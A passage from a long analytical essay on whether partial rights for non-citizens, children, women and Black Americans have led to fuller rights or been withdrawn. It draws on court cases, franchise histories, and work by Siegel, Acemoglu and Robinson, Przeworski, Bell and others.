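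The other tool is *expressio unius*, the legal maxim that to mention one thing is to exclude others. If a legislature grants a class one right by name, a court may conclude that it meant to withhold the rights it did not name. English judges reasoned this way in *Beresford-Hope v. Lady Sandhurst* (1889), when they unseated a woman from a county council because Parliament had expressly let women vote for the council but had not said whether they could serve on it.

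The justices used a similar contrast in the non-citizen cases. The Fourteenth Amendment protects "persons", but the later amendments that forbid states to deny the vote because of race, sex or age protect only "citizens". Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter in *Sugarman*, cited this and other mentions of citizenship in the Constitution to argue that states could generally treat citizens and non-citizens differently. Blackmun drew a narrower inference for the majority. He cited the congressional debates of 1866 as evidence that the Fourteenth Amendment's framers knew it would not give non-citizens the vote.

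An inference from silence is harder to rebut than a stated difference, because the judge claims only that the legislature chose the exclusion, not that it is fair. The inference can also make a small grant of rights worse than none. Before the grant, advocates could argue that general words such as "person" or "voter" already included the group, but the express mention of one right suggests that those words never did. The legislature can override the inference with another statute, though, and the inference may be mistaken, since legislators who didn't mention a further right may not have thought about it.

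### Concessions that strengthen what remains

Reva Siegel, a legal historian at Yale, describes a slower process she calls "preservation through transformation". When people challenge a group's unequal status, legislators and judges give up some of the rules that enforce it and the old reasons for those rules. They then defend the remaining rules with reasons that are more acceptable at the time.

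Her article *The Rule of Love* (1996) traces this in the law on marital violence. The common law had let a husband physically punish his wife because he was the head of the household and was responsible for her conduct. By the 1870s American judges had rejected that right, but many still refused to act against violent husbands, now citing family privacy. In 1868, for example, North Carolina's supreme court upheld the acquittal of a man who had whipped his wife with a switch. The court said it was not relying on any right to whip her, and reasoned that exposing family life to public view would do more harm than leaving minor violence unpunished.

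This process blocks a consistency argument by changing the rationale. Once advocates had convinced people that a husband was not his wife's master, that point no longer helped them. They now had to argue about privacy, which many people valued for other good reasons.

The law on non-citizens partly fits this pattern. In 1915 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, defended a ban on employing them on public works by saying that a state may use its resources for the profit of its members. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in the 1970s, and the rules that survived were justified as protecting self-government. Justice Blackmun traced most of New York's citizenship rules for jobs to fear of foreigners during the First World War. By 1979 the state's lawyer was defending the citizenship rule for teachers by arguing that children need to learn from people who can vote.

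Siegel's account is easy to apply in hindsight, because every incomplete reform leaves something in place that somebody will defend with a newer reason. Whether a concession strengthened what remained depends on what would have happened without it. For non-citizens, concessions probably didn't strengthen the remaining exclusions. Before *Graham*, courts had upheld much broader exclusions than those for troopers and teachers, and by Tirres's account the litigation overturned hundreds of laws and left thousands more practically unenforceable.

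### Where non-citizens have voted

Voting in the United States has not always required citizenship. Wisconsin's 1848 constitution let immigrants vote once they had declared an intention to become citizens, and many other states and territories that wanted settlers did the same. Most had withdrawn the right by the end of the First World War, and Arkansas was the last to do so, in 1926.

Raskin, in *Legal Aliens, Local Citizens* (1993), describes the American electorate as a circle that has widened over time. He cites the political theorist Judith Shklar's remark that the theory of natural rights makes it "very difficult to find good reasons" for excluding anyone from full membership. Non-citizens, however, gained voting rights and later lost them. Their initial gains are also not good evidence that consistency arguments work, since the states were competing for immigrants.

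Recent attempts to widen noncitizen voting again have had little success. New York City's council voted in 2021 to let permanent residents and other immigrants with permission to work vote in city elections, but the state's highest court struck the law down in March 2025, before anyone had voted under it. In November 2024, Wisconsin voters amended their constitution to say that only citizens may vote.

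New Zealand has gone further than any American state does now. It used to let British subjects from abroad vote without becoming New Zealand citizens, while other immigrants had to naturalise. In 1975 Parliament ended this difference by giving the vote in national elections to all permanent residents who have lived in the country for a year. Australia had the same inconsistency, but it responded by restricting the vote. It has required new voters to be citizens since January 1984, although British subjects already on the electoral roll kept their votes.

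So two neighbouring countries with similar institutions faced the same inconsistency and removed it in opposite ways. The pressure to be consistent may have helped end the old rule in both, but it did not determine what replaced it. Even in New Zealand, permanent residents who are not citizens cannot stand for Parliament.

### Children

Children are the other large class whose rights have stayed partial. For much of the twentieth century, American juvenile courts dispensed with ordinary criminal procedure on the theory that they were helping a child rather than punishing him. In 1964 an Arizona judge sent 15-year-old Gerald Gault to a state institution for up to six years over an obscene telephone call. An adult would have faced at most a $50 fine or two months in jail. In *In re Gault* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a child who might be locked up has the right to know the charges, to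 have a lawyer, to question witnesses and to remain silent. Two years later, in *Tinker v. Des Moines*, it ruled that a school could not suspend pupils for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War unless it had reason to expect serious disruption.

*Gault* did not even lead to all the rights of adult defendants. In 1971 the Court declined to require juries in juvenile trials, partly because juries would turn an informal and protective hearing into a full contest between two sides. The reasons for these rights also help explain why they have not brought children the vote. Being locked up by mistake hurts a child at least as much as an adult, which justifies a lawyer but has no bearing on whether the child can choose a government. *Tinker* comes closer to supporting a vote for children, because the armbands expressed a political opinion, but people may speak freely without showing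 good judgment.

In 1971 the Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 throughout the United States. The campaign's slogan, "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", was an argument from consistency, but it was based on conscription and did not draw on *Gault* or *Tinker*. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. These changes made the excluded group smaller but did not change the position of anyone still in it.

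### Leaving the class

People who think partial rights lead to fuller rights can reply that non-citizens and children are special cases because their status, unlike Lucy Stone's status as a woman, is temporary. A permanent resident can usually apply for American citizenship after five years, and a child grows up.

Judges have also relied on immigrants' ability to become citizens. Rehnquist objected in *Sugarman* that the plaintiffs were not "forever encumbered" with their status. In *Ambach*, Powell wrote that the two plaintiffs had "chosen to classify themselves", since both could have applied for citizenship and had refused. The legal scholar Owen Fiss is troubled by laws that keep immigrants out of work, but he thinks it sensible to reserve political rights for citizens as long as naturalisation remains practical and fairly cheap.

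Letting people leave an excluded class makes the exclusion less unfair, but it also removes those most likely to fight it, and people who expect to leave have less reason to organise. Daiil Park applied for citizenship in 1974, the year he lost his voting case, and became a citizen in 1978. Non-citizens who sued over state discrimination had no large movement behind them, and their lawyers were often focused mainly on other issues. Foley's lawyers came from a legal service for the elderly poor, which Tirres thinks took the case because state troopers also had to be under 30 when they applied. But someone who thinks that rights depend on power could argue that non-citizens lost because they lacked stronger support.

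The chance to naturalise does not explain everything the Court did. In *Nyquist v. Mauclet* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that denied student aid to non-citizens, even though the law made an exception for those who had applied for citizenship. The chance to naturalise therefore did not justify withholding an ordinary benefit. Foley, by contrast, could not naturalise in time. He became a permanent resident in 1974, and by the time he qualified for citizenship he would have been too old to apply to the state police. The Court acknowledged this in a footnote but still ruled against him.

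Judges can be more generous to people who cannot change their situation. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that Texas could not deny free schooling to children who were in the country unlawfully, partly because the children had no control over their status. The ruling gave them access to school but no political rights.

Asian immigrants were barred from becoming citizens for much longer. From 1790 federal law reserved naturalisation for white people, and in 1870 Congress extended it to people of African descent but not to Asians. While they were barred, Asian immigrants did not gain the vote as non-citizens. California and other states instead took away their right to buy farmland, by forbidding it to "aliens ineligible to citizenship". Congress removed the last racial bars to naturalisation in 1952, which let Asian immigrants become citizens but did not change the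 rights of those who remained non-citizens.

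## The view that power decides, and that rights can be taken back

Asian immigrants could not vote against the California legislators who barred them from buying farmland. People who hold the third view of how rights grow think rights usually depend on power in this way. On their view, those in power extend a right when they benefit from it or fear the consequences of refusing, and may withdraw it once the benefit or fear is gone. Consistency arguments provide the wording, but whether anyone acts on them depends on power.

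### Why an elite would give away votes

In the nineteenth century, the propertied classes of western Europe gave the vote to poorer men, who could then use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that handing over money instead would not have worked, because a frightened elite can pay today but cannot convince anyone that it will keep paying.

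In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority and sets a tax each year, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds. The tax has a ceiling, because above it people would switch to work that the state cannot tax. In most years the poor cannot overthrow the government. In some years, with probability q, they can, though a revolution would destroy part of the wealth they hoped to seize. The rich can respond by taxing themselves, but the poor know they will stop as soon as the danger passes. The rich can instead extend the vote, which lets poor voters set the tax from then on.

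As an invented example, suppose the highest possible tax gives each poor person 10 a year, and people value next year's money at 90% of this year's. Under democracy, each poor person gets 10 every year, which is worth 100 today. Under elite rule, they get 10 now and 10 in each later dangerous year, which is worth 10 + 90q, where q is the chance that a later year is dangerous. Suppose also that a revolution would be worth 50 to each of them. If one year in ten is dangerous, the elite's payments are worth only 19, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If eight years in ten are dangerous, the payments are worth 82, and the elite can keep its power by paying.

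A working class that can threaten revolution nearly all the time is less likely to win the vote than one that can rarely do so. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. They later corrected the proposition that states the cut-off between these outcomes, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The argument that a frightened elite's promises are hard to believe doesn't depend on exactly where the cut-off lies.

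This is an argument for escalation from political rights to the social rights that Marshall described, because people who can vote can defend what they win. But in the model, giving the vote to some of the poor achieves nothing unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back, and argue in a footnote that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Their own account of France contains an exception. All men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, and a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them.

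Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence comes from Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas caused these reforms, since educated people all over Europe had known them for decades and the elites of Sweden and Germany conceded much later than those of Britain and France. That is a fair point about timing, but Grey's words are weaker evidence. He was addressing a Parliament full of landowners, and fear of revolution was the argument most likely to persuade them, whatever his own reasons were.

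### Threats for poor men, elections for women

Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, tested the idea on worldwide data since the beginning of representative government. He thought some of the earlier evidence relied on the assumption that whatever happened after a reform was a consequence of it. He also objected to Acemoglu and Robinson's German example, because Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified and they have to explain this away as ineffective. His own results nevertheless support their main claim that extensions of the vote to poorer classes were responses to the threat of revolution.

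Votes for women had a different cause. Once poorer men could vote, rival parties organised them, and those parties supported or opposed women's suffrage according to how they expected women to vote. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds the same pattern in the 44% of countries, the largest group, where women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Politicians there backed reform when they faced real competition and thought women would favour their party. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt likewise trace wives' property rights to men's interests as fathers of daughters. Acemoglu and Robinson, however, attribute British women's enfranchisement mostly to changed social values. They quote the suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst's claim that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised", but do not think the suffragettes' bombs seriously threatened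 revolution.

On Przeworski's account, then, one extension of the vote helped bring about another by changing which votes politicians needed, much as Tocqueville predicted. No politician had to notice an inconsistency. This is escalation, but it depends on the earlier right being a vote and on the excluded group being useful to somebody.

Przeworski's statistics cannot show how often rights are lost. For lack of space, he set aside cases where countries narrowed the suffrage. He also left out the United States, where many of the best-documented losses happened, because its states made their own voting rules.

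### Interest convergence

Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools in court for about a hundred years before the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that states could not segregate public schools by race. Earlier judges had usually told officials to make the separate schools equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, Bell (1980) asks what had changed by 1954.

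Bell, a Harvard law professor who had litigated desegregation cases, argued that Black people's interest in equality "will be accommodated only when it converges with the interests of whites". He considered a syllogism by the legal scholar Charles Black: the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to disadvantage Black people significantly as a race; segregation does so massively and on purpose; therefore the amendment forbids segregation. Bell found this logically persuasive, but he thought many white people who accepted equality in the abstract would reject the conclusion once it threatened their own position.

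He identified three such interests that existed in 1954. Segregation embarrassed the United States in its competition with communist countries for influence in Asia and Africa, as lawyers for both the federal government and the Black plaintiffs argued. Black veterans had fought for freedom and come home to discrimination and violence, and their anger worried officials. Some white business leaders saw segregation as an obstacle to industrialising the South. By the 1970s these interests had faded. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Court limited judges' power to combine a mostly Black city school district with white suburban ones, and praised local control of schools.

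In a later lecture, *Brown v. Board of Education* (2004), Bell added that policymakers abandon a remedy when they fear it threatens white people's superior status. He compared Black Americans to the residents of a poor neighbourhood where a company has hired a builder to put up a shopping centre. The residents would benefit from the centre, and may have spent money expecting it to open, but they cannot sue if the builder backs out, because the contract was not made for their benefit.

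Bell's account explains the timing of *Brown* better than the syllogism does, since the syllogism was as good in 1900 as in 1954. But his claim that gains come only when interests converge is weak, because he allows that "racial justice – or its appearance" may sometimes be among the interests that policymakers care about, and almost any gain would then fit. He also concedes that the principle of equality was enough to motivate some white people, though too few to bring about reform alone. On his account, then, consistency arguments can win a minority of supporters, and the rest support reform because it serves their interests.

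The political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith also treated argument as a secondary cause of progress in *The Unsteady March* (1999). They found only three periods of substantial progress towards racial equality in American history: around the Revolution, around the Civil War, and from the Second World War into the 1960s. In each, a large war required Black Americans' labour or military service, the nature of the enemy led politicians to justify the war by appealing to equality, and a protest movement pressed them to act on those appeals. When these pressures eased, progress stopped or reversed.

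The protesters argued that leaders should act consistently with their stated principles, and this worked when the leaders had just used those principles to justify a war. However, Klinkner and Smith had only three episodes to draw on, and they chose their conditions knowing how each episode ended. In Przeworski's data, which exclude the United States, countries with larger or faster-growing armed forces were no more likely to extend the vote.

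### New Jersey in 1807 and Pennsylvania in 1838

New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to "all Inhabitants" of full age who were worth £50 and had lived in their county for a year. *Women's Suffrage in New Jersey 1776-1807* (2020) explains that this allowed unmarried women and free Black people with enough property to vote. The Museum of the American Revolution has found 163 women on nine surviving poll lists from 1800 to 1807, and Rutgers University Libraries says as many as 10,000 women may have voted in the state.

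In November 1807 the legislature restricted the vote to free, white, male citizens. The same act opened it to all white men who paid taxes, whether or not they had £50. The Museum of the American Revolution's *How Did Women Lose the Vote?* traces the change largely to party politics. Both parties had courted women's votes, and each accused the other of manipulating them. That February, in an election over where to put the Essex County courthouse, two factions of the ruling Democratic-Republicans had cheated so much that there were more ballots than eligible voters. With a presidential election coming, the party blamed women and Black voters and took away their right to vote.

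The constitution had no procedure for amendment, so the legislators passed an ordinary statute and presented it as settling "doubts" about what the constitution meant. Seven years earlier, a legislator had written to a newspaper that the constitution gave the vote to "maids and widows black or white". The historians Judith Apter Klinghoffer and Lois Elkis, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *For a Few Decades in the 18th Century*, report no sign of public agitation over single women's votes before they gained them in 1776 or when they lost them in 1807. Because no movement had formed to win the vote, none was in place to defend it. But the lack of agitation in 1776 is also a problem for the view that power decides, because it leaves unclear whose interest the original grant served.

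Pennsylvania's constitution of 1790 gave the vote to "every freeman" who paid tax. Black men voted in some counties, but officials in Philadelphia kept them from voting by refusing to assess them for tax. Latzko's *The Disenfranchisement of Black Pennsylvanians in the 1838 State Constitution* describes the convention that met in 1837 to revise the document. In June, delegates voted 61 to 49 against a proposal to limit suffrage to white men. One delegate had pointed out that some Black men in Bucks County were worth between $20,000 and $100,000, and that people with such a stake in society ought to vote.

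That October, Democrats lost five of six contests in Bucks County, one of them by two votes, and blamed 39 Black voters. In January 1838 the convention reversed itself and inserted the word "white" by 77 to 45. Voters approved the whole constitution by 113,971 to 112,759. Black Philadelphians protested that the convention had taken away a right "peaceably enjoyed during forty-seven years".

Party interest explains much of this. Democrats expected Black men to vote for their opponents, and all but three of the 61 Democrats who voted in January supported the ban. But support among the other parties' delegates also rose, from 6 to 19, though they stood to lose Black men's votes. Latzko finds that delegates from counties with proportionally more Black residents tended to oppose the ban. The debates were full of open racism and warnings of white violence, and the Bucks County dispute had set off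 public meetings and petitions against Black suffrage.

The right became more vulnerable when it seemed to affect a result. If that is typical, using a partial right can make it harder to keep. The historian Alexander Keyssar, whose work the Scholars Strategy Network summarises, finds that American efforts to restrict voting have tended to follow expansions that added many new voters.

Each state took the vote from only some of its voters. New Jersey took it from women and Black men while giving it to poorer white men, who were numerous and whose support both parties needed. Tocqueville's rule that each concession leads to another held only for the men who were gaining strength.

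### The South after 1890

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny the vote because of race, and by the 1890s Black men in the South had been voting for a generation. White Democrats had already used fraud and violence against them, especially after federal troops withdrew from their remaining posts in 1877. Starting with Mississippi in 1890, Southern states rewrote their constitutions to exclude Black voters without mentioning race. They used poll taxes, literacy tests and questions that registrars could make as difficult as they chose. Most of Mississippi's population was Black at the time, but their numbers alone did not protect their right to vote.

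Louisiana's 1898 constitution required voters to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300. It exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Almost no Black men in the state could vote then. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Jackson Giles, a Black man in Montgomery, Alabama, had voted for years before registrars turned him away under the state's new constitution. He sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 others. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, a court that added his name to the list would be joining in it. He added that if most white people in Alabama meant to keep Black people from voting, a court order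 would not stop them, and that Giles should seek help from the state or Congress. But the state had excluded him, and he had no vote with which to influence Congress.

Holmes's second reason comes close to stating as law the view that power decides. The amendment had not been repealed and still supported a strong legal argument, but most of the people it was written for had lost the right. A count of repealed laws would therefore miss this reversal.

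### Withdrawals since 2013

Congress restored the vote in the South with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 5 of the act required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. Congress renewed Section 5 for 25 years in 2006, and the Senate vote was 98 to 0. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places were covered, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress has not agreed on a new formula, so Section 5 has had almost no effect since. Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked.

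The majority in *Shelby County* also argued from consistency. It reasoned that states are equal, so treating some of them differently must be justified by differences that exist today.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended a constitutional right to abortion that the Court had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* 49 years earlier. In 1992 the Court had kept the core of that right partly because people had organised their lives around it. The majority in 2022 answered that judges can weigh reliance on a contract or a property title, but not this more general kind of reliance. The Constitution did not change between the 1992 and 2022 decisions, but every justice had been replaced except Clarence Thomas, who had wanted to overrule *Roe* in 1992.

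*Dobbs* also shows that withdrawing one right can raise the question of whether consistency requires withdrawing others. The majority reasoned mainly that a right to abortion was not deeply rooted in the nation's history. The dissenters replied that the same was true of rights to contraception and same-sex marriage. The majority answered that abortion is different because it destroys potential life. Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider those other rights as well, but so far his colleagues have not followed him.

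Reliance did count for something outside the courts. Voters in Michigan and Ohio responded to *Dobbs* by writing abortion rights into their state constitutions.

The most recent reversal concerns Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which applies nationwide. Congress amended it in 1982 to forbid practices that leave minority voters with less opportunity to elect the representatives they want, even if nobody intended that. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but after the 2020 census the state drew only one majority-Black district out of six. Black voters sued under Section 2, and in 2024 the legislature created a second. Voters who described themselves as "non African American" then challenged the new map.

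On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Louisiana's 2024 map was unconstitutional. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court reasoned that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had not required a second majority-Black district, so complying with it could not justify the state's use of race in drawing one.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act remains law, but commentators disagree about how much protection it still offers. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) reported that the Court had stopped short of gutting it. Pamela Karlan, a voting-rights scholar writing in Just Security, argues that the ruling reduced Section 2 to the ban on deliberate vote dilution already in the Constitution. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called the decision the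 last step in a "now-completed demolition" of the act.

Later events mostly support Karlan and Kagan. PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026) reports that a month later the state's legislature passed a map that removed one of its two majority-Black districts. In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* undid that win. An election-law expert quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thinks the results of the November midterms may have softened the immediate effect but not the long-term one. In *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction* (Russell, 2026), the historian Gregory Downs compares the recent rulings to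 the loss of federal protection after the Civil War. The scale is very different, because Black Louisianans can still register and vote in 2026. They have lost a legal claim to districts in which their votes are likely to elect their preferred candidate.

These cases show that rights can be lost after they are granted. They don't show that such losses are common, because anyone who looks for reversals will find some, and there is no count here of the rights that survived. The cases suggest that rights are at risk when one party doesn't need the votes of the people who hold them, or when those people depend on a court or a distant government to enforce them.

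### Laws meant to turn only one way

Lawyers have tried to build legal ratchets, which let rights expand but not shrink. The best-known American attempt comes from *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). New York required voters to be literate in English, and the Supreme Court had held in 1959 that literacy tests were not in themselves unconstitutional. In the Voting Rights Act, Congress nevertheless exempted people who had finished sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school taught in Spanish. The Court upheld the exemption. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that if Congress could decide for itself what equal protection required, it could also decide that equal protection required less. Justice William Brennan answered in a footnote that Congress had power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees but none to "restrict, abrogate, or dilute" them.

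On this reading, Congress could raise protection above the level the Court had set but could not lower it. This limit does not stop the Court from lowering the level itself, or Congress from repealing a statute that goes beyond the constitutional minimum. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court also limited Congress's power to raise protection, ruling that Congress may remedy violations of the amendment but may not redefine what counts as one. Someone also has to decide whether a given change raises or lowers protection. Louisiana's second majority-Black district strengthened one group's representation, but the plaintiffs in *Callais* persuaded the Court that it violated other voters' right to equal treatment.

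Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act was a more literal ratchet. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Court interpreted it to forbid changes that would leave minority voters worse off than before, a standard called non-retrogression. A covered city could keep an unfair system but could not make it worse. The standard worked while officials in Washington had to approve each change, a requirement that *Shelby County* ended.

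International human rights law has a principle of the same name. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) requires states to work towards fully realising rights such as health, education and social security, as far as their resources allow. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 1990 that deliberate steps backwards need "the most careful consideration" and full justification. A government that wants to cut must therefore prove that the cut is justified, which it can do by showing, for example, that a recession left no reasonable alternative. The committee cannot strike down a law, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

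The American Convention on Human Rights (1969) has a stricter rule, which bars countries that have abolished the death penalty from bringing it back. The convention also lets a country withdraw with a year's notice. Trinidad and Tobago, which had kept the death penalty, gave notice of withdrawal in 1998 after a dispute about executions. Rules like these make a right harder to take away, and they delay an undecided government. They depend on courts and officials who are willing to apply them, and that willingness was missing in the worst reversals.

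### What a lost right leaves behind

Defenders of the ratchet can reply that reversals are seldom complete. The Southern states made the Fifteenth Amendment ineffective but could not delete it, and Congress relied on its power to enforce that amendment when it passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Lawyers likewise revived the Fourteenth Amendment to challenge segregation. Campaigners trying to recover a right also don't have to persuade people that it is imaginable. When Lucy Stone asked New Jersey's legislature for the vote in 1867, she could remind its members that women in the state had once had it.

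The reply is right about the text, but the delays were long.

| | Lost the vote | Regained it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men in New Jersey | 1807 | 1870 | 63 |
| Women in New Jersey | 1807 | 1920 | 113 |
| Black men in Pennsylvania | 1838 | 1870 | 32 |
| Most Black Louisianans | 1898 | 1965 | 67 |

Most of the people who lost these rights died without getting them back. Anyone who says that the argument survived is therefore giving up the claim that grants are seldom reversed, and making the weaker claim that a past grant makes a future one more likely. Even the weaker claim is hard to establish, because Black men in New Jersey and Pennsylvania regained the vote through the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870, at the same time as Black men in Northern states that had never let them vote.

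Appeals to old legal text can also fail. In 1912 Mary Philbrook, New Jersey's first woman lawyer, argued in *Carpenter v. Cornish* that the act of 1807 had been unconstitutional and that women in the state had never lawfully lost the vote. The court rejected the claim, and New Jersey's women waited another eight years for the Nineteenth Amendment.

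## Did women's property and education rights bring the vote?

When the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920, wives in almost every state could already own property and keep their wages, and women had been earning degrees for nearly 80 years. British women also gained property rights and schooling before the vote. We would expect this order if people used each right to argue for the next, but also if something else, such as the growth of cities and schools, brought about all of these rights one after another.

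### Coverture and the property acts

Coverture gave a wife's legal rights to her husband. A single woman could own land, make contracts and write a will, much as a man could, but once she married, her husband owned her wages and controlled her land, and she could not sue without him.

The history of single women counts against the idea that private-law rights lead to political ones. Widows and women who never married had most private-law rights in England and America for centuries, but they could not vote except in a few places, such as New Jersey before 1807.

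Mississippi passed one of the first married women's property acts in 1839. It mainly concerned enslaved people. A wife could now own them free of her husband's debts, but he still managed them and took the income from their work. New York's 1848 act went further and let a wife keep what she had brought to the marriage or later inherited, and an 1860 act added her wages. In Britain, Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and almost all their other property in 1882. Despite its early property act, Mississippi rejected the Nineteenth Amendment and did not ratify it until 1984.

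Only men elected and sat in the legislatures that passed these acts. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, ask why such legislatures would reduce husbands' power. In their economic model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights but gains when other men's wives have them, partly because he wants his daughters' husbands to treat them well. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and the model assumes that mothers care more about children's welfare than fathers do, so giving mothers more say leads to more schooling. Men vote to share power with their wives once education pays enough for these gains to outweigh the power they would lose at home.

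The timing roughly fits. The average American woman had almost seven children in 1800 and about three and a half in 1900, while primary schooling spread from under half of children to nearly all. Campaigners also talked more about children. Of the London *Times* articles that mentioned women's rights, 23% also mentioned education in 1840–69, and 41% did in 1870–99. Doepke and Tertilt warn against relying on this count because many articles mention women's rights only in passing.

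Geddes and Lueck (2001), in *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, compared American states at each census from 1850 to 1920. They estimated the chance that a state had passed both a property act and an act giving wives their own earnings. States with more people in large cities, more wealth per person and more girls in school were more likely to have both. A state that was average on all three measures had about a 75% chance of having both acts. If all three were one standard deviation below average, the chance fell to between 12% and 20%.

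Cities and schools are therefore plausible causes of both women's property rights and, later, their right to vote. Geddes and Lueck did not study the vote, but their figures make it unlikely that property acts were enough to produce it. By 1880, 30 of the 38 states had passed both kinds of act, and none of them let women vote in general elections. The first places to do so were in the West, where Wyoming's territorial legislature passed a property act for wives and gave women the vote in the same session, in 1869. It seems more likely that the same legislators favoured both rights than that one right led to the other.

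Campaigning for the vote may also have helped women to win rights to their property and earnings. Geddes and Lueck found that the longer a state had had a women's suffrage organisation, the more likely it was to pass the property and earnings acts.

Doepke and Tertilt suggest a way that property rights could have led to the vote, but they leave testing it to future research. Fathers who wanted their daughters to keep their new rights had a reason to let women vote, because women would not vote to restore their husbands' power. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of poor men's suffrage relies on the same idea, that voters can protect what they have won.

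### Taxation as an argument for the vote

Owning property gave suffragists an argument for the vote and a tax they could refuse to pay. In a letter quoted by Tutt, Elizabeth Cady Stanton, a leader of the American movement, wrote to a women's rights convention in 1852. She urged women in states where they could own property to "never pay another tax" until they had full civil and political rights, even if officials seized and sold their goods. Lucy Stone told the same convention that one such refusal would do more good than all the conventions in the world, and a few years later she refused to pay tax herself.

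Widows and single women, however, could make this argument without the property acts. In 1778 Hannah Lee Corbin, a Virginia widow, complained to her brother, the politician Richard Henry Lee, that widows paid tax on their property but could not vote. The declaration that Stanton helped write at Seneca Falls in 1848 made the same complaint on behalf of the single woman. It said that the government "recognizes her only when her property can be made profitable to it". Abby and Julia Smith, the Connecticut sisters whose cows the town seized in 1874, were also single. The property acts mainly increased the number of women who could make this complaint.

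Tutt asked why the familiar slogan "no taxation without representation" played so small a part in the American campaign. Few women refused to pay their taxes, because they risked losing their property. Opponents also attacked every step of the argument, including the claim that women were unrepresented. They said that a man voted on behalf of his whole household. Siegel's *She the People* discusses this defence and the suffragists' reply that women were entitled to govern themselves.

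The property acts weakened the argument that a husband's vote also represented his wife. By protecting a wife's money from her husband, a legislature accepted that their interests could conflict. But opponents could also use the acts to argue that each new right made the vote less necessary. In 1889 the novelist Mary Ward and about a hundred other British women published an appeal against women's suffrage, arguing that Parliament had already corrected the main legal injustices to women without women's votes.

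The slogan supported votes only for taxpayers, so suffragists disagreed about whether to accept that limit. Tutt found that their opponents were divided too, since neither side knew whether a limited vote would lead to votes for all women or prevent them. Lewis Butterfield, who studied the speeches and writings of women's rights associations from 1848 to 1890, found that campaigners used the slogan both to include and to exclude poorer women and Black women.

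Louisiana's constitution of 1898, which took the vote from most Black men, let women who paid property tax vote on questions of taxation. This was almost exactly what the slogan "no taxation without representation" implied. That rationale covered only taxpayers voting on taxes, and the state gave women no general vote in the following 22 years. Its legislature also refused to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment.

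Tutt thinks the argument became stronger after 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax. Until then, suffragists had mostly complained about state and local taxes on property.

British campaigners formed the Women's Tax Resistance League in 1909, with the slogan "No vote, no tax". Some 220 women refused to pay. One of them, the doctor Elizabeth Wilks, exposed an inconsistency in the law. Under the Married Women's Property Act of 1882, her earnings belonged to her alone, but income tax law still treated a wife's income as her husband's. Officials therefore demanded the tax from Mark Wilks, a schoolteacher who could not afford it. They imprisoned him in 1912 and released him after about two weeks, amid public ridicule of the government. The inconsistency lasted until 1990, when Britain began taxing husbands and wives separately, 62 years after Parliament gave women the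 vote on equal terms.

### Schooling and the school vote

Education made it harder to claim that women could not understand politics, and it produced women who could lead a campaign. Oberlin College in Ohio admitted women from 1833, and Lucy Stone graduated from it in 1847.

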